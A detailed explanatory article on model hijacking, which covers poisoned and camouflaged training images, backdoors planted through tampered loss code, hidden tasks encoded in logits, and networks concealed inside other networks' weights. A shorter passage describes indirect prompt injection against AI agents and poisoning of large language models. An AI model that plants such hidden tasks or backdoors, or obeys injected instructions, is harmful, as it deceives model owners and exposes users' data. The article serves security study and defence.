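# Model hijacking: attacks that make a neural network perform a hidden task

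## What does it mean to hijack a model for a hidden task?

Model hijacking is an attack in which someone with influence over a neural network's training makes the network learn a second task without its owner's knowledge. The network still does the job its owner advertises. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) proposed the attack in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* and tested it on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

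One hijacked classifier sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. It is right on 89.2% of ordinary test photographs, about half a percentage point below a network trained on clean data. Suppose its owner puts it online for anyone to use. A visitor who knows about the hidden task can send it a disguised picture of a handwritten digit and work out the digit from the class it returns. In the experiment this worked for 99% of the digits. The owner never meant to offer a digit reader and has no obvious reason to look for one.

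Digits are an easy test case, but nobody would hijack a model just to read them. The tasks that worried Salem and colleagues included recognising faces in pornographic films and guessing people's sexuality from their faces. They built neither, and their closest experiment was a hidden task that sorted celebrity portraits by makeup, smile and open mouth. It was much less accurate than the digit reader.

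### Classifiers, poisoned data and backdoors

A classifier is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture as a list of pixel values and puts out one probability for each class. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training sets the weights: the trainer collects pictures with known labels, measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels with a formula called a loss function, and changes the weights step by step to make the total smaller. For a network F with weights Θ, training pictures x₁, x₂, … and labels z₁, z₂, …, training looks for the Θ that minimises

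L(F_Θ(x₁), z₁) + L(F_Θ(x₂), z₂) + …

where L is the loss. Nothing in this sum depends on what a label means. If enough pictures of handwritten threes carry the label "cat", then weights that produce "cat" for a handwritten three lower the loss, just as weights that produce "cat" for a cat do.

The owner then measures accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled pictures that were not used in training. This is the usual check on a finished model, and it covers only the kinds of picture the owner thought to include.

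Data poisoning exploits the trainer's reliance on examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Salem gives a simple example, a picture of an apple labelled "banana", in *How attackers can hijack machine learning models* (2022), an article from CISPA, the German research centre where he did the work. Such crude poisoning is fairly easy to catch because the altered data look wrong and the model gets worse at its job.

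A backdoor is harder to notice. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained three networks to recognise US traffic signs. Each network's training data included stop signs with a different small sticker at the bottom, labelled as speed-limit signs. On signs without a sticker, the networks averaged between 87% and 90% accuracy, against 90% for a clean network, so they would pass a validation test. But they classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The group also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and one of the networks labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

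The sticker in this experiment is the trigger, the feature that switches on the attacker's behaviour. The payload, what the model does once triggered, is to output a single fixed label. Gu and colleagues also built a slightly more complex version for handwritten digits, in which a mark in the corner of the picture makes the network return the next digit up, so a marked 4 is labelled as a 5. The output now varies with the picture, but the network is still recognising digits as intended, whereas a hijacked model performs a different task.

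### The four requirements

Salem and colleagues count a model as hijacked when the attacker can use it, after training, for a task of the attacker's own that differs from the original one. They presented the attack at NDSS, a computer security conference, in April 2022, and the published version sets four requirements for a successful attack:

1. The model does its original task about as well as a clean model, or better.
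2. The poisoned examples look like the owner's own training data.
3. The model gives correct answers to the hidden task when the inputs are camouflaged, meaning that the attacker has changed them to look like inputs for the original task.
4. The model does no better than guesswork, or at least far worse, on hidden-task inputs without camouflage.

A hijacked model passes a validation test because its accuracy on the original task is unchanged, and camouflage hides the poisoned images from anyone who looks through the training data. When Salem and colleagues mixed undisguised digits into the photographs, accuracy on the hidden task was half a percentage point higher than with disguised ones. But thousands of grey digits are easy to spot among colour photographs, so their Chameleon attacks use a separate neural network to disguise them.

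Salem and colleagues want the model to fail on plain inputs as a further layer of stealth. A suspicious owner who tested it on ordinary handwritten digits would find it right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten digits. Failure on plain inputs also keeps the hidden task private to the attacker, since a stranger without the camouflaging tool would get little use out of it.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Osmosis Distillation*, replace this list with four properties of their own. They leave out failure on plain inputs and instead require that the attack need very few poisoned examples and work on whatever network architecture the victim chooses. Researchers also disagree about how hijacking relates to backdoors. Salem and colleagues treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the hidden task is "give this label to anything that carries the trigger", while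 other researchers class a whole hidden task as a kind of backdoor.

### Reading "cat" as 3

A photograph classifier has no output for the digit 3. It can only return one of its ten classes, so the attacker needs a private table, the label mapping, that pairs each class with an answer to the hidden task. Salem and colleagues ignored meaning and paired the labels in order. With the CIFAR-10 classes in their usual order, and counting from zero, the table looks like this:

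| Class the model returns | airplane | automobile | bird | cat | deer | dog | frog | horse | ship | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit the attacker reads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The attacker uses the table twice, the first time before training, to label the poisoned data. The attacker disguises a picture of a handwritten 3 as a CIFAR-10 photograph, labels it "cat" and adds it to the training data. The attacker does the same with thousands of other digits, labeling every 7 "horse" and every 9 "truck".

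Once the model is in service, the attacker uses the table in reverse. To identify a new handwritten digit, say a 3, the attacker disguises it as a photograph and sends it to the model. If the model returns "cat", the attacker looks up "cat" in the table and correctly reads 3. If it returns "dog", the attacker reads 5, which is wrong. Hidden-task accuracy is the share of these readings that are correct. The owner's records would show only a slightly odd photograph and the model's answer. Someone who sends a real photograph of a cat also gets "cat" and takes it as the ordinary label.

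The attacker can pair the hidden task's answers with the model's classes in any way, as long as the pairing stays the same and each answer has its own class. A ten-class model cannot tell 26 letters apart in one query, because at least one class would have to stand for three or more letters. Salem and colleagues tried using two queries, the first to find which group of answers the input belongs to and the second to pick the answer within that group, but hidden-task accuracy fell below 30%. *CAMH* (2024) later presented a method for hidden tasks that have a different number of classes from the original task.

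### Who is involved, and where an attacker can get in

The attacker plants the hidden task and later uses it. The owner is whoever had the model made for its original task. The host runs the model and answers queries. In the scenario Salem and colleagues describe, one company is both owner and host. The owner and host are different when a firm downloads a finished model from a model hub, a platform where people publish trained models, and offers it to its own customers. The firm then hosts a model without having seen how it was trained.

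An attacker has to be able to plant the hidden task and later query the model. NIST makes a similar point about backdoors, which require control over both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. An outsider who wants free computing would gain little from hijacking a model that runs only inside a company, on the company's own pictures.

The most direct way to hijack a model is through its training data. Salem and colleagues assume only that the attacker can add examples to this data. Their attacker knows nothing about the target network, and they prepared the disguise with a network of a different design. *Two-in-One* (2023) makes the same assumption for models that generate text. Owners who pool data from many contributors are exposed to this attack, and so are users of federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model by sending in updates computed on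 their own data. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) applies the attack to that setting.

How much of the training data the attacker must supply matters a good deal. Salem and colleagues tried no fewer than 10,000 disguised digits, a poisoning rate of 17%, which is a lot for one contributor to add unnoticed. Shi and colleagues used only fifty pictures per class, but in their scenario the victim trains on nothing else. The attacker publishes a small synthetic dataset made to stand in for a much larger one, and the victim downloads it to save time.

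Evidence suggests that the poisoned share of a large language model's training data can be tiny. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text) and found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack barely changed with the size of the dataset. However, they planted backdoors, and a model has to learn more to perform a full second task than to produce one triggered response, so the finding may not carry over to hijacking.

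An attacker can also hijack a model through its training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the code that computes the loss. Their attacker never sees the training data or the finished model, because the altered code creates poisoned examples while the victim trains the model. In one demonstration, a network that counts the faces in a photograph also learned to recognise particular people. Such code often comes from open-source projects with many contributors, and the tests for three popular ones checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

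An owner may also pay someone else to do the training. In the case that Gu and colleagues analyse, the customer specifies the network, receives the weights and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. A dishonest trainer can therefore add any hidden behaviour that keeps accuracy on that set high enough. People who download a model from a hub face the same risk, and retraining the model for a new purpose may not remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures but only 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

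Salem and colleagues foresaw two harms to the owner of a hijacked model. The owner could take the blame for an illegal or unethical service that the model provides without their knowledge. The owner could also end up paying for the attacker's computing, because the attacker no longer has to host their own model.

### Other attacks that go by the name

Security writers also use "hijacking" for several other attacks on AI systems. Agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection, targets language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. The attacker puts instructions into a message or web page, which the agent then follows, for instance by sending off its user's private data. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, reports on a contest in which more than 400 people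 made over 250,000 attempts at this. They hijacked each of the 13 leading models in the contest at least once. This kind of attack doesn't change the model's weights.

In "LLMjacking", criminals steal a company's credentials for a large language model and run it at the company's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have been left with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases. As with a hidden task, the wrong party pays, but in LLMjacking the thief uses the model for its normal work.

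A model file can also carry ordinary malware. *Models Are Codes* (2024) explains how an attacker can insert code when saving a model, so that it runs on the computer of anyone who loads the model. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a large model hub, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a program for remotely controlling Windows computers at the end of the model files. A scan for malicious code would not detect a hijacked classifier, because its file contains only weights.

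Some researchers also apply the term to models that nobody has tampered with. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) uses it for attacks that infer something from a clean model's outputs that the model wasn't trained to predict, such as the identity of a person in a picture it has scored for emotion. The attacker can be the model's operator, who cites the vendor's good reputation as proof of good conduct while secretly using the same camera feed to track minorities.

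## How can one network carry out two unrelated tasks?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, so an attacker who controls the training process can teach the network a second task by adding a loss for that task. These attacks are the clearest example because the attacker doesn't have to disguise the hidden task's examples from an owner who might inspect the data.

### Two losses on one output layer

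Developers often train one network for several tasks quite openly. The tasks share most of the layers, and each has an output layer of its own. A hijacker has to manage without the extra output layer, because the owner expects the model to return one set of answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, whose attack hides in the code that computes the loss, therefore use the single existing output layer for both tasks. Their code replaces the ordinary loss with

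ℓ = α₀ℓ₀ + α₁ℓ₁

where ℓ₀ is the loss on ordinary pictures with their ordinary labels, and ℓ₁ is the loss on pictures that carry a trigger, with labels of the attacker's choosing. The coefficients α₀ and α₁ set how much each loss counts. For a hidden task, the attacker's code works out a label for each picture separately.

The two losses can both decrease because they are computed on different inputs. A plain picture of a cat counts only towards ℓ₀, and the same picture with the trigger counts only towards ℓ₁. The trigger gives the network a reliable way to tell the two kinds of input apart. If the trigger were already common in ordinary pictures, the two losses would favour different labels for the same pictures, and no set of weights could do well on both.

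The coefficients need care. If α₁ is too small the network never learns the hidden task, and if it is too large the original task suffers. An attacker who runs the training can try several values and keep the best. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker can't, because the code runs out of sight on the victim's computer, so the code has to choose the coefficients itself. It does this with the multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the two losses, MGDA picks the coefficients that

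minimise ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither coefficient below zero.

The double bars stand for length, so the algorithm looks for the shortest blend of the two gradients. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain that a small step in the direction opposite this blend lowers both losses, unless the blend has a length of zero. In that case, no small step lowers both.

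A network with two weights can show the effect. Suppose g₀ is (2, 0) and g₁ is (−1, 1). With equal coefficients of 0.5, the blend is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the original task's loss but leaves the hidden task's loss unchanged. MGDA instead sets the coefficients to 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a blend of (0.2, 0.6), and a small step against that lowers both losses at an equal rate. For two tasks, α₀ can be computed directly as (g₁ − g₀)·g₁ / ‖g₀ − g₁‖², clipped to between 0 and 1.

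MGDA has drawbacks too. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods, and that it can settle on any of the possible trade-offs between the tasks without letting the user choose which. A hijacker would want to choose one that protects accuracy on the original task.

### A number reader that adds and multiplies

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's "calculator" is a small network whose main task is to read handwritten two-digit numbers, a simplified version of what cheque-reading software does. They made 60,000 pictures by placing two digits from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, side by side. The network has 100 labels, one for each number from 00 to 99. One pattern of pixels in the lower left corner makes it add the two digits, and another makes it multiply them. Given a picture of 73, the network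 outputs 73 if there is no pattern, 10 with the first pattern and 21 with the second. Both hidden tasks fit the existing labels because two digits never add up to more than 18 or multiply to more than 81.

They trained the network with MGDA and, for comparison, with three equal coefficients that stayed fixed throughout:

| Training | Reads the number | Adds the digits | Multiplies the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
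| Clean | 95.8% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Hidden tasks, fixed coefficients | 94.5% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Hidden tasks, MGDA | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The clean network gets almost 10% on addition because for numbers below ten, such as 07, the sum of the digits is the number itself.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that MGDA has an advantage of 3% or more on the original task, but the difference in their own figures is 1.6 percentage points. Fixed coefficients already work well here, so MGDA is mostly useful to an attacker who can't watch the training and correct badly chosen coefficients.

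Addition is also fairly close to the original task, because the network has to recognise the same two digits in all three cases and the trigger changes only what it does with them. The second experiment comes closer to an unrelated task.

### A face counter that identifies people

The original task in this experiment is to count the faces in a photograph, as a shop or an office might do to measure how busy it is. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 22,424 training pictures and 2,444 test pictures from PIPA, a collection of photographs of 2,356 people, tagged with who appears in each. The network has five labels: one, two, three, four, and five or more faces. They started from ResNet18, a widely used image network that already had general training on photographs, and trained it for ten more rounds.

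The hidden task is to identify four people, chosen at random from those with more than 90 photographs each. When the attacker turns off a particular pixel, the network should output which of the four is in the picture. It must use the same five labels it uses for counting faces, so one label stands for "none of them" and each of the others stands for one person. The attacker could read the answers from published attendance figures. The malicious code needs the identities of the people in the training pictures, which it can get from the tags or by running its own face classifier.

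The data are unbalanced for both tasks. Some 14,000 of the training photographs show one face and about 800 show four, so the trainers drew pictures from the rarer classes more often. The imbalance is far worse for the hidden task, because more than 22,000 photographs show none of the four targets. A network that labelled every picture "none of them" would be right on 98% of the training pictures but would never identify a target. To prevent this, the attacker's code divides the loss on each picture by the number of pictures with the same hidden label, so that the few hundred photographs of the targets count as much as the thousands of others.

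Accuracy at counting faces fell from 87.3% to 86.9%, while accuracy at recognising the four targets rose from 4% to 62%. The initial 4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five labels, presumably because the clean network's answers follow the number of faces.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider 62% accuracy high, given that neither the network design nor the way of drawing pictures suits face identification. The network is still wrong more than a third of the time on a list of only four people, all of whom appear in the training data. That accuracy might be enough to follow someone who passes the same camera many times, since repeated sightings would average out some of the errors, but it would be a poor basis for acting on a single photograph.

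### How much one answer can carry

Better training couldn't have made this model identify a fifth person in one query, because it had no label left. A model that returns one of K labels reveals at most log₂K bits per answer, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. That limit is 2.32 bits for five labels, 3.32 for ten, and 6.64 for the calculator's hundred. Picking out one of all 2,356 people in PIPA takes 11.2 bits, or at least five perfectly reliable answers from the face counter. The attacker would need several triggers, each making the model answer a different question about the picture, because sending the same picture again would return the same label. The calculator shows that one network can support at least two triggers.

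Errors reduce the amount further. Suppose that all K answers are equally common, that each is right with probability p, and that the errors spread evenly over the other labels. An answer then carries

log₂K − H(p, q, …, q) bits, with q = (1 − p)/(K − 1),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A face counter that was right 62% of the time on each of its five answers would give away only about 0.6 bits per query. The hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier that reads digits with 99% accuracy gives away about 3.2 of its possible 3.32 bits.

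The limit applies to any model, however the attacker trained it. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) relies on this limit in its design for advertising software that runs an untrusted model in a web browser. A small trusted program checks the model's labels, adds random errors and releases them at most once a week per website. By the same formula, a malicious model could send out no more than about 5.3 bits per site per week, so it would need more than three weeks to send an 18-bit code that identifies the browser.

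Many models, however, return more than a label. Before a classifier picks a class, it computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Some services return the probabilities or the logits along with the label. These numbers have many decimal places, so they can carry far more than log₂K bits.

*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) showed how to put two answers into one output number. Suppose a model reports the probability that a person is smiling. Anything above 50% means "smiling", so 95% and 75% give the same label. The attacker trains the model to give probabilities far from 50% for one group of people and closer to 50% for another. A user sees a smile detector with varying confidence, but the attacker can also tell which group the person belongs to from how far the number is from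 50%. This needs no trigger, and the model gives both answers for every picture.

One test of this used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. A clean smile detector was 92.2% accurate, and its output was almost useless for predicting whether the person was male. The hijacked version detected smiles with 91.6% accuracy, and its output predicted the person's sex with 96.0% accuracy, close to the 97.7% of a network trained only to predict sex.

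The hidden task can have more classes than the original one. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a model to sort faces into two age groups while its two logits also encoded which of five racial categories the person belonged to. Age accuracy stayed at 83%. A small second network predicted the racial category from the logits with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for a clean model. This fell to 53.8% when the attacker saw only the probabilities. The two probabilities add up to one, so each determines the other and together they can encode less than two logits.

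Scores can also reveal extra information when nobody has tampered with the model. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three clean models that take pictures and text whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The one-word reply carries a single bit. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly added information about things that affect the reply, such as blur. But a language model computes a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and a simple classifier could reliably identify the sphere's size and material from a larger set of the highest logits, although the question didn't ask about either.

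### CAMH and its private layer

*CAMH*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, uses the logits to get past the class limit in model hijacking. The attacker controls the training completely, either as a contractor or by uploading a finished model to a hub, and can later read the logits through the host's service.

During training, the attacker adds one layer after the output layer. This layer computes C₂ scores, one for each class of the hidden task, as weighted sums of the original task's C₁ logits. The attacker then removes the layer and keeps it, so the published model looks like an ordinary classifier with C₁ classes. To use the hidden task, the attacker sends the model a picture, runs the returned logits through the private layer and takes the class with the highest score.

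In one experiment, a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes also learned to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Two signs may both get the label "3" but differ in how high the network scores 3 and which digits score next highest. The private layer learns which pattern of scores belongs to which sign.

The attacker also adds the same pattern of noise to every hidden-task picture, both in training and in use. Training adjusts this pattern to bring the pictures closer to what the network handles in its original task. The attacker doesn't try to fool a human viewer, because the owner never sees these pictures during training. Training alternates between a step that improves the original task and one that improves the hidden task. In *CAMH*'s written description, the hidden-task step changes the network's own weights as well as the private layer and the noise, but the paper's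 step-by-step listing leaves out the network's weights. The written description must be right, since some of the paper's results would be impossible if the network had never learned from hidden-task pictures.

*CAMH* measures success with two ratios:

- The camouflage ratio is the hijacked model's accuracy on the original task, divided by the accuracy of a clean model.
- The exploitability ratio is the hijacked model's accuracy on the hidden task, divided by the accuracy of a model trained only for that task.

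The camouflage ratio was about 98% or higher in all the main experiments. It occasionally passed 100%, when the extra data made the network slightly better at its original task. The exploitability ratio was above 85% for most pairs of tasks. When the original task was recognizing traffic signs and the hidden one was recognizing house numbers in street photographs, the camouflage ratio was 99.5% and the exploitability ratio was 94.2%.

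The weakest pairs scored a little over 60% on exploitability. One was the digit reader with the traffic signs, where the hidden task has over four times as many classes as the original and the pictures look nothing alike. ResNet34, a deeper network than ResNet18, did almost ten percentage points better on that pair. Exploitability is a ratio to the accuracy of a dedicated network, so the hidden task's actual accuracy is lower than these scores. A dedicated ResNet18 gets about 93% of the traffic signs right, so a ratio of 60% means about 56% of signs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the dedicated network reaches only 62%, so a ratio of 85% would mean about 52%.

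*CAMH* also includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each one contributes. The original task was handwritten digits and the hidden task house numbers, and the figures are exploitability ratios:

| Parts in use | ResNet18 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.2% | 88.4% |
| Noise only | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| Private layer only | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Both | 94.7% | 93.3% |

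The first row shows plain joint training, in which the network learns both tasks through its ordinary output layer. This already achieves most of the full method's performance, and on ResNet18, adding only the private layer makes the results very slightly worse. But both tasks in this test have ten classes, so the ablation doesn't measure how much the layer helps when the numbers of classes differ, which is what it was designed for.

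*CAMH* uses the same pair of tasks to compare its attack with the Chameleon attacks of Salem and colleagues, which it rebuilt from the published description. The Chameleon attacks scored below 10%, while *CAMH* scored above 94%. Since plain joint training reaches 92%, nearly all of this gap must come from controlling the training and not having to disguise the pictures, and very little from the noise and the layer.

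With the private layer, a small part of the hidden task runs on the attacker's side. For the traffic signs, the layer combines the ten logits into 43 scores, which needs fewer than 500 weights. It receives only the logits, not the picture, so the host's network has to recognise the sign. However, the host's computer never produces the final answer, and without the layer nobody can tell from the model's output which sign it has recognised. The attack also depends on the host returning logits.

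### A second network in the same weights

In the attacks described so far, both tasks use the same network with its weights in the same arrangement, so they can share what it has learned about edges, shapes and faces. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) removes this shared learning with TrojanNet, a method that stores two networks in one set of weights. A secret key rearranges the weights to turn the first network into the second.

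The key determines a permutation, a way of reshuffling the weights within each layer. If a layer's weights are (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8), the key might reorder them as (0.3, 0.5, 0.8, −1.2). The numbers are the same, but they now connect different parts of the network, which therefore computes something else entirely. Guo and colleagues write h for the network in its normal order and h_π for the reshuffled one, and train both at once by minimising

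L = L_public(h) + L_secret(h_π).

At each training step, every weight receives two corrections, one for its position in the public network and one for its position in the secret network. The goal is to find a value for each weight that works in both positions.

Sharing a network hardly damaged either task. Guo and colleagues found that ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on house numbers when trained for a single task. With one task public and the other secret, the figures were 94.4% and 98.0%. When they put four tasks into one network under four different keys, no task lost more than 0.7 percentage points. With ten keys, each for a separate network trained on the same task, the average loss was 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet18 lost more accuracy than ResNet50 in every comparison, which supports the idea that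 the extra networks use spare capacity.

TrojanNet serves a different purpose from the other attacks. Guo and colleagues imagine an industrial spy who hides a company's secret model inside a harmless one that the company is about to publish. An accomplice downloads the public model and uses a key to reorder its weights, which produces the secret model. Sending pictures to a hosted copy wouldn't work, because the host runs the weights in their normal order. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that malicious software on the host's machine could reorder the weights when the model loads or while it runs, but this requires much more access than sending queries. At least in the basic version, the secret task also can't have more classes than the public model has outputs.

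Guo and colleagues proved that the general problem of finding such a network is NP-complete. No known method can quickly decide in every case whether some reshuffling of a model's weights meets a target loss on test pictures for the suspected task. Some hidden networks could still be easy to find. Detection is also difficult in practice because a network with no hidden task can appear to have one. When Guo and colleagues reshuffled the weights of a clean CIFAR-100 network to resemble those of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible, the result classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, although the weights had never been trained for that task.

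That result also shows why the length of the key matters. The weights in one layer of ResNet50 can be arranged in about 10^152,336 orders, and specifying one of them takes around half a million bits. An order chosen freely from so many can alone hold most of the second network. A TrojanNet key is only a few hundred bits long, and can even be a memorable password, so the second network has to be in the weights.

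### Where the spare room comes from

A network can carry out two unrelated tasks only if it has spare capacity. Malekzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with points on a flat surface. Each point has two unrelated properties, and a different straight line separates the values of each property. A simple linear classifier can draw only one line. If it always gets the first property right, it does no better than chance on the second, and any improvement on the second lowers its accuracy on the first by the same amount. Two such classifiers combined have twice the capacity and can output a single number that gives both properties perfectly.

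Modern networks can store a great deal of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained hundreds of language models and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Memorizing the labels of 10,000 digits, the smallest number that Salem and colleagues planted, takes about 33,000 bits. At that rate, roughly 9,000 parameters would be enough, and modern networks have millions or billions. This gives only a sense of scale, because image classifiers may store less per parameter and memorizing labels wouldn't let a model read new digits. Adapters, which are compact sets of extra weights that people train and share to adjust a large model, can also store information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured about 2 bits per parameter in one case, which it treats as a lower bound.

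Networks also save space by overlapping what they store. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) explains that only a few of a network's features are active for any one input, so several can share the same internal directions without often interfering with each other. But a change that strengthens one feature can still disturb another. A hidden task with its own trigger or its own kind of picture should be less affected, because its features are rarely active at the same time as those of the original task.

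*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis, directly links a model's spare capacity to backdoors. It defines the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs that a model can memorise on top of the correct classifier. If this number is above zero for inputs that carry a trigger, a backdoor attack exists. If it is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but practical training still has to find them.

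In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compared how easily backdoors can be trained into networks that learn new internal features and into "lazy" networks, whose features barely change. If the poisoned share of the training data shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in a lazy network but only 10 times stronger in one that learns features. Feature learning, which makes modern networks good at their tasks, therefore also makes them easier to backdoor. The analysis covers backdoors with a trigger, not full hidden tasks.

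Some evidence suggests that whole hidden tasks fit into newer kinds of network too. *BADTV* (2025) planted them in task vectors, which are files that record how a model's weights changed when it learned a skill. Other people can add a task vector to their own copy of the model to give it the same skill. A vector for sorting satellite pictures also carried a hidden task, recognising handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs. The hidden task succeeded around 80% of the time on two vision transformers (image models with the same basic design as language models) and slightly less often on another type of network.

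## How can poisoned images plant a hidden task in a classifier?

An attacker who can only contribute training pictures can't add a loss for the hidden task, so the classifier has to learn the task from the pictures alone. Salem and colleagues found that plain handwritten digits work very well for this. An owner who expects photographs would notice thousands of digits, so the Chameleon attack disguises them.

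### Blending two pictures into one

Chameleon needs hidden-task pictures, such as digits, and cover pictures that resemble the owner's data. A network called the Camouflager blends one of each. It has two encoders, one for the cover and one for the hidden-task picture, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing it. The Camouflager joins the two lists end to end, and a third network, the decoder, turns the joined list into the blended picture.

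Write x_o for the cover, x_h for the hidden picture and x_c for the blend. The attacker trains all three networks together to minimise

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖.

The double bars stand for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The first term, the visual loss, compares the blend with the cover pixel by pixel to keep the look of the cover. The second term, the semantic loss, compares the blend's features with the hidden picture's to keep the hidden picture's content. Features are numbers that a trained image network, the feature extractor F, computes shortly before it picks a class. Salem and colleagues used the second-to-last layer of MobileNetV2, a small network that anyone can download.

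Both terms can be small at once because a faint pattern spread across a photograph can change its features a great deal while changing each pixel only slightly.

Neither term involves the victim's network or any labels, so the attacker can train the Camouflager in advance and use it against several models. Salem and colleagues reused the Camouflagers they had trained for CIFAR-10, unchanged, to hijack a classifier for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Hidden-task accuracy was 99.5% for digits and 76.3% for a task using faces.

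While training the Camouflager, the attacker pairs covers with hidden pictures at random and changes the pairs in every round, so the Camouflager learns to hide any digit under any cover. The attacker needs this later because, when using the model to identify a digit, they don't yet know the answer and can't choose a cover to match it. The victim's network has to learn to ignore the cover in blended pictures.

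Random pairing could also let an owner notice the poisoning by comparing a sample of pictures with their labels, even without spotting a hidden digit. A photograph of a truck with a 3 hidden in it still looks like a truck, but its label is "cat". With ten equally common digits, about nine in ten poisoned pictures would have a label that contradicts what a person sees. Salem and colleagues tested how closely the blends resemble real photographs, but not whether the labels look right.

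### Why similar pictures need a third term

Chameleon works best when the hidden pictures look nothing like the covers. Salem and colleagues also tried to hide a face task in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The task was to sort CelebA portraits into eight classes, one for each combination of makeup, smile and open mouth. Accuracy was only 65.7% with Chameleon, compared with 80.0% with undisguised portraits.

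They suggest two reasons. Faces contain more information than grey digits, so there is more to hide. Portraits also resemble CIFAR-10 photographs more than digits do. When the group plotted 100 random pictures from each collection on a plane, with similar pictures close together, the portraits and photographs mixed while the digits formed a separate cluster. If a cover and a hidden picture have similar features, the blend's features stay close to the cover's. The victim's network is then trained on a real photograph and a blend that have nearly identical features but different labels.

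Adverse Chameleon adds a third term to push them apart:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖ − ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖

The minus sign means that the Camouflager can lower its loss by moving the blend's features away from the cover's. Suppose a single feature has the value 0 for the cover, 10 for the hidden picture and 4 for the blend. In the original formula, the semantic loss is 6, and moving the blend's value from 4 to 5 lowers it by 1. With the third term, the two feature terms add up to 6 − 4 = 2, and the same move brings them to 5 − 5 = 0, a drop of 2.

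The third term therefore doubles the pull towards the hidden picture's features, while the visual loss pulls towards the cover as strongly as before. This pull towards the hidden features stops once the blend reaches 10. At 12, the feature terms add up to 2 − 12 = −10, the same as at 10, so the Camouflager can't keep lowering its loss by making the features more extreme.

Adverse Chameleon raised accuracy on the face task from 65.7% to 73.7%.

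### What the experiments achieved

In the main experiments, Salem and colleagues trained the Camouflager with 10,000 hidden-task pictures, then used it to disguise 40,000 hidden-task pictures, which they added to the owner's data. The owner's network was a ResNet18. The table shows its accuracy on both tasks, and the last column gives the results for undisguised pictures.

| Original task | Hidden task | Clean model, original task | Hijacked model, original task | Hidden task, disguised | Hidden task, undisguised |
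|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 89.7% | 89.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Faces | Digits | 80.4% | 81.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 89.7% | 85.9% | 73.7% | 80.0% |
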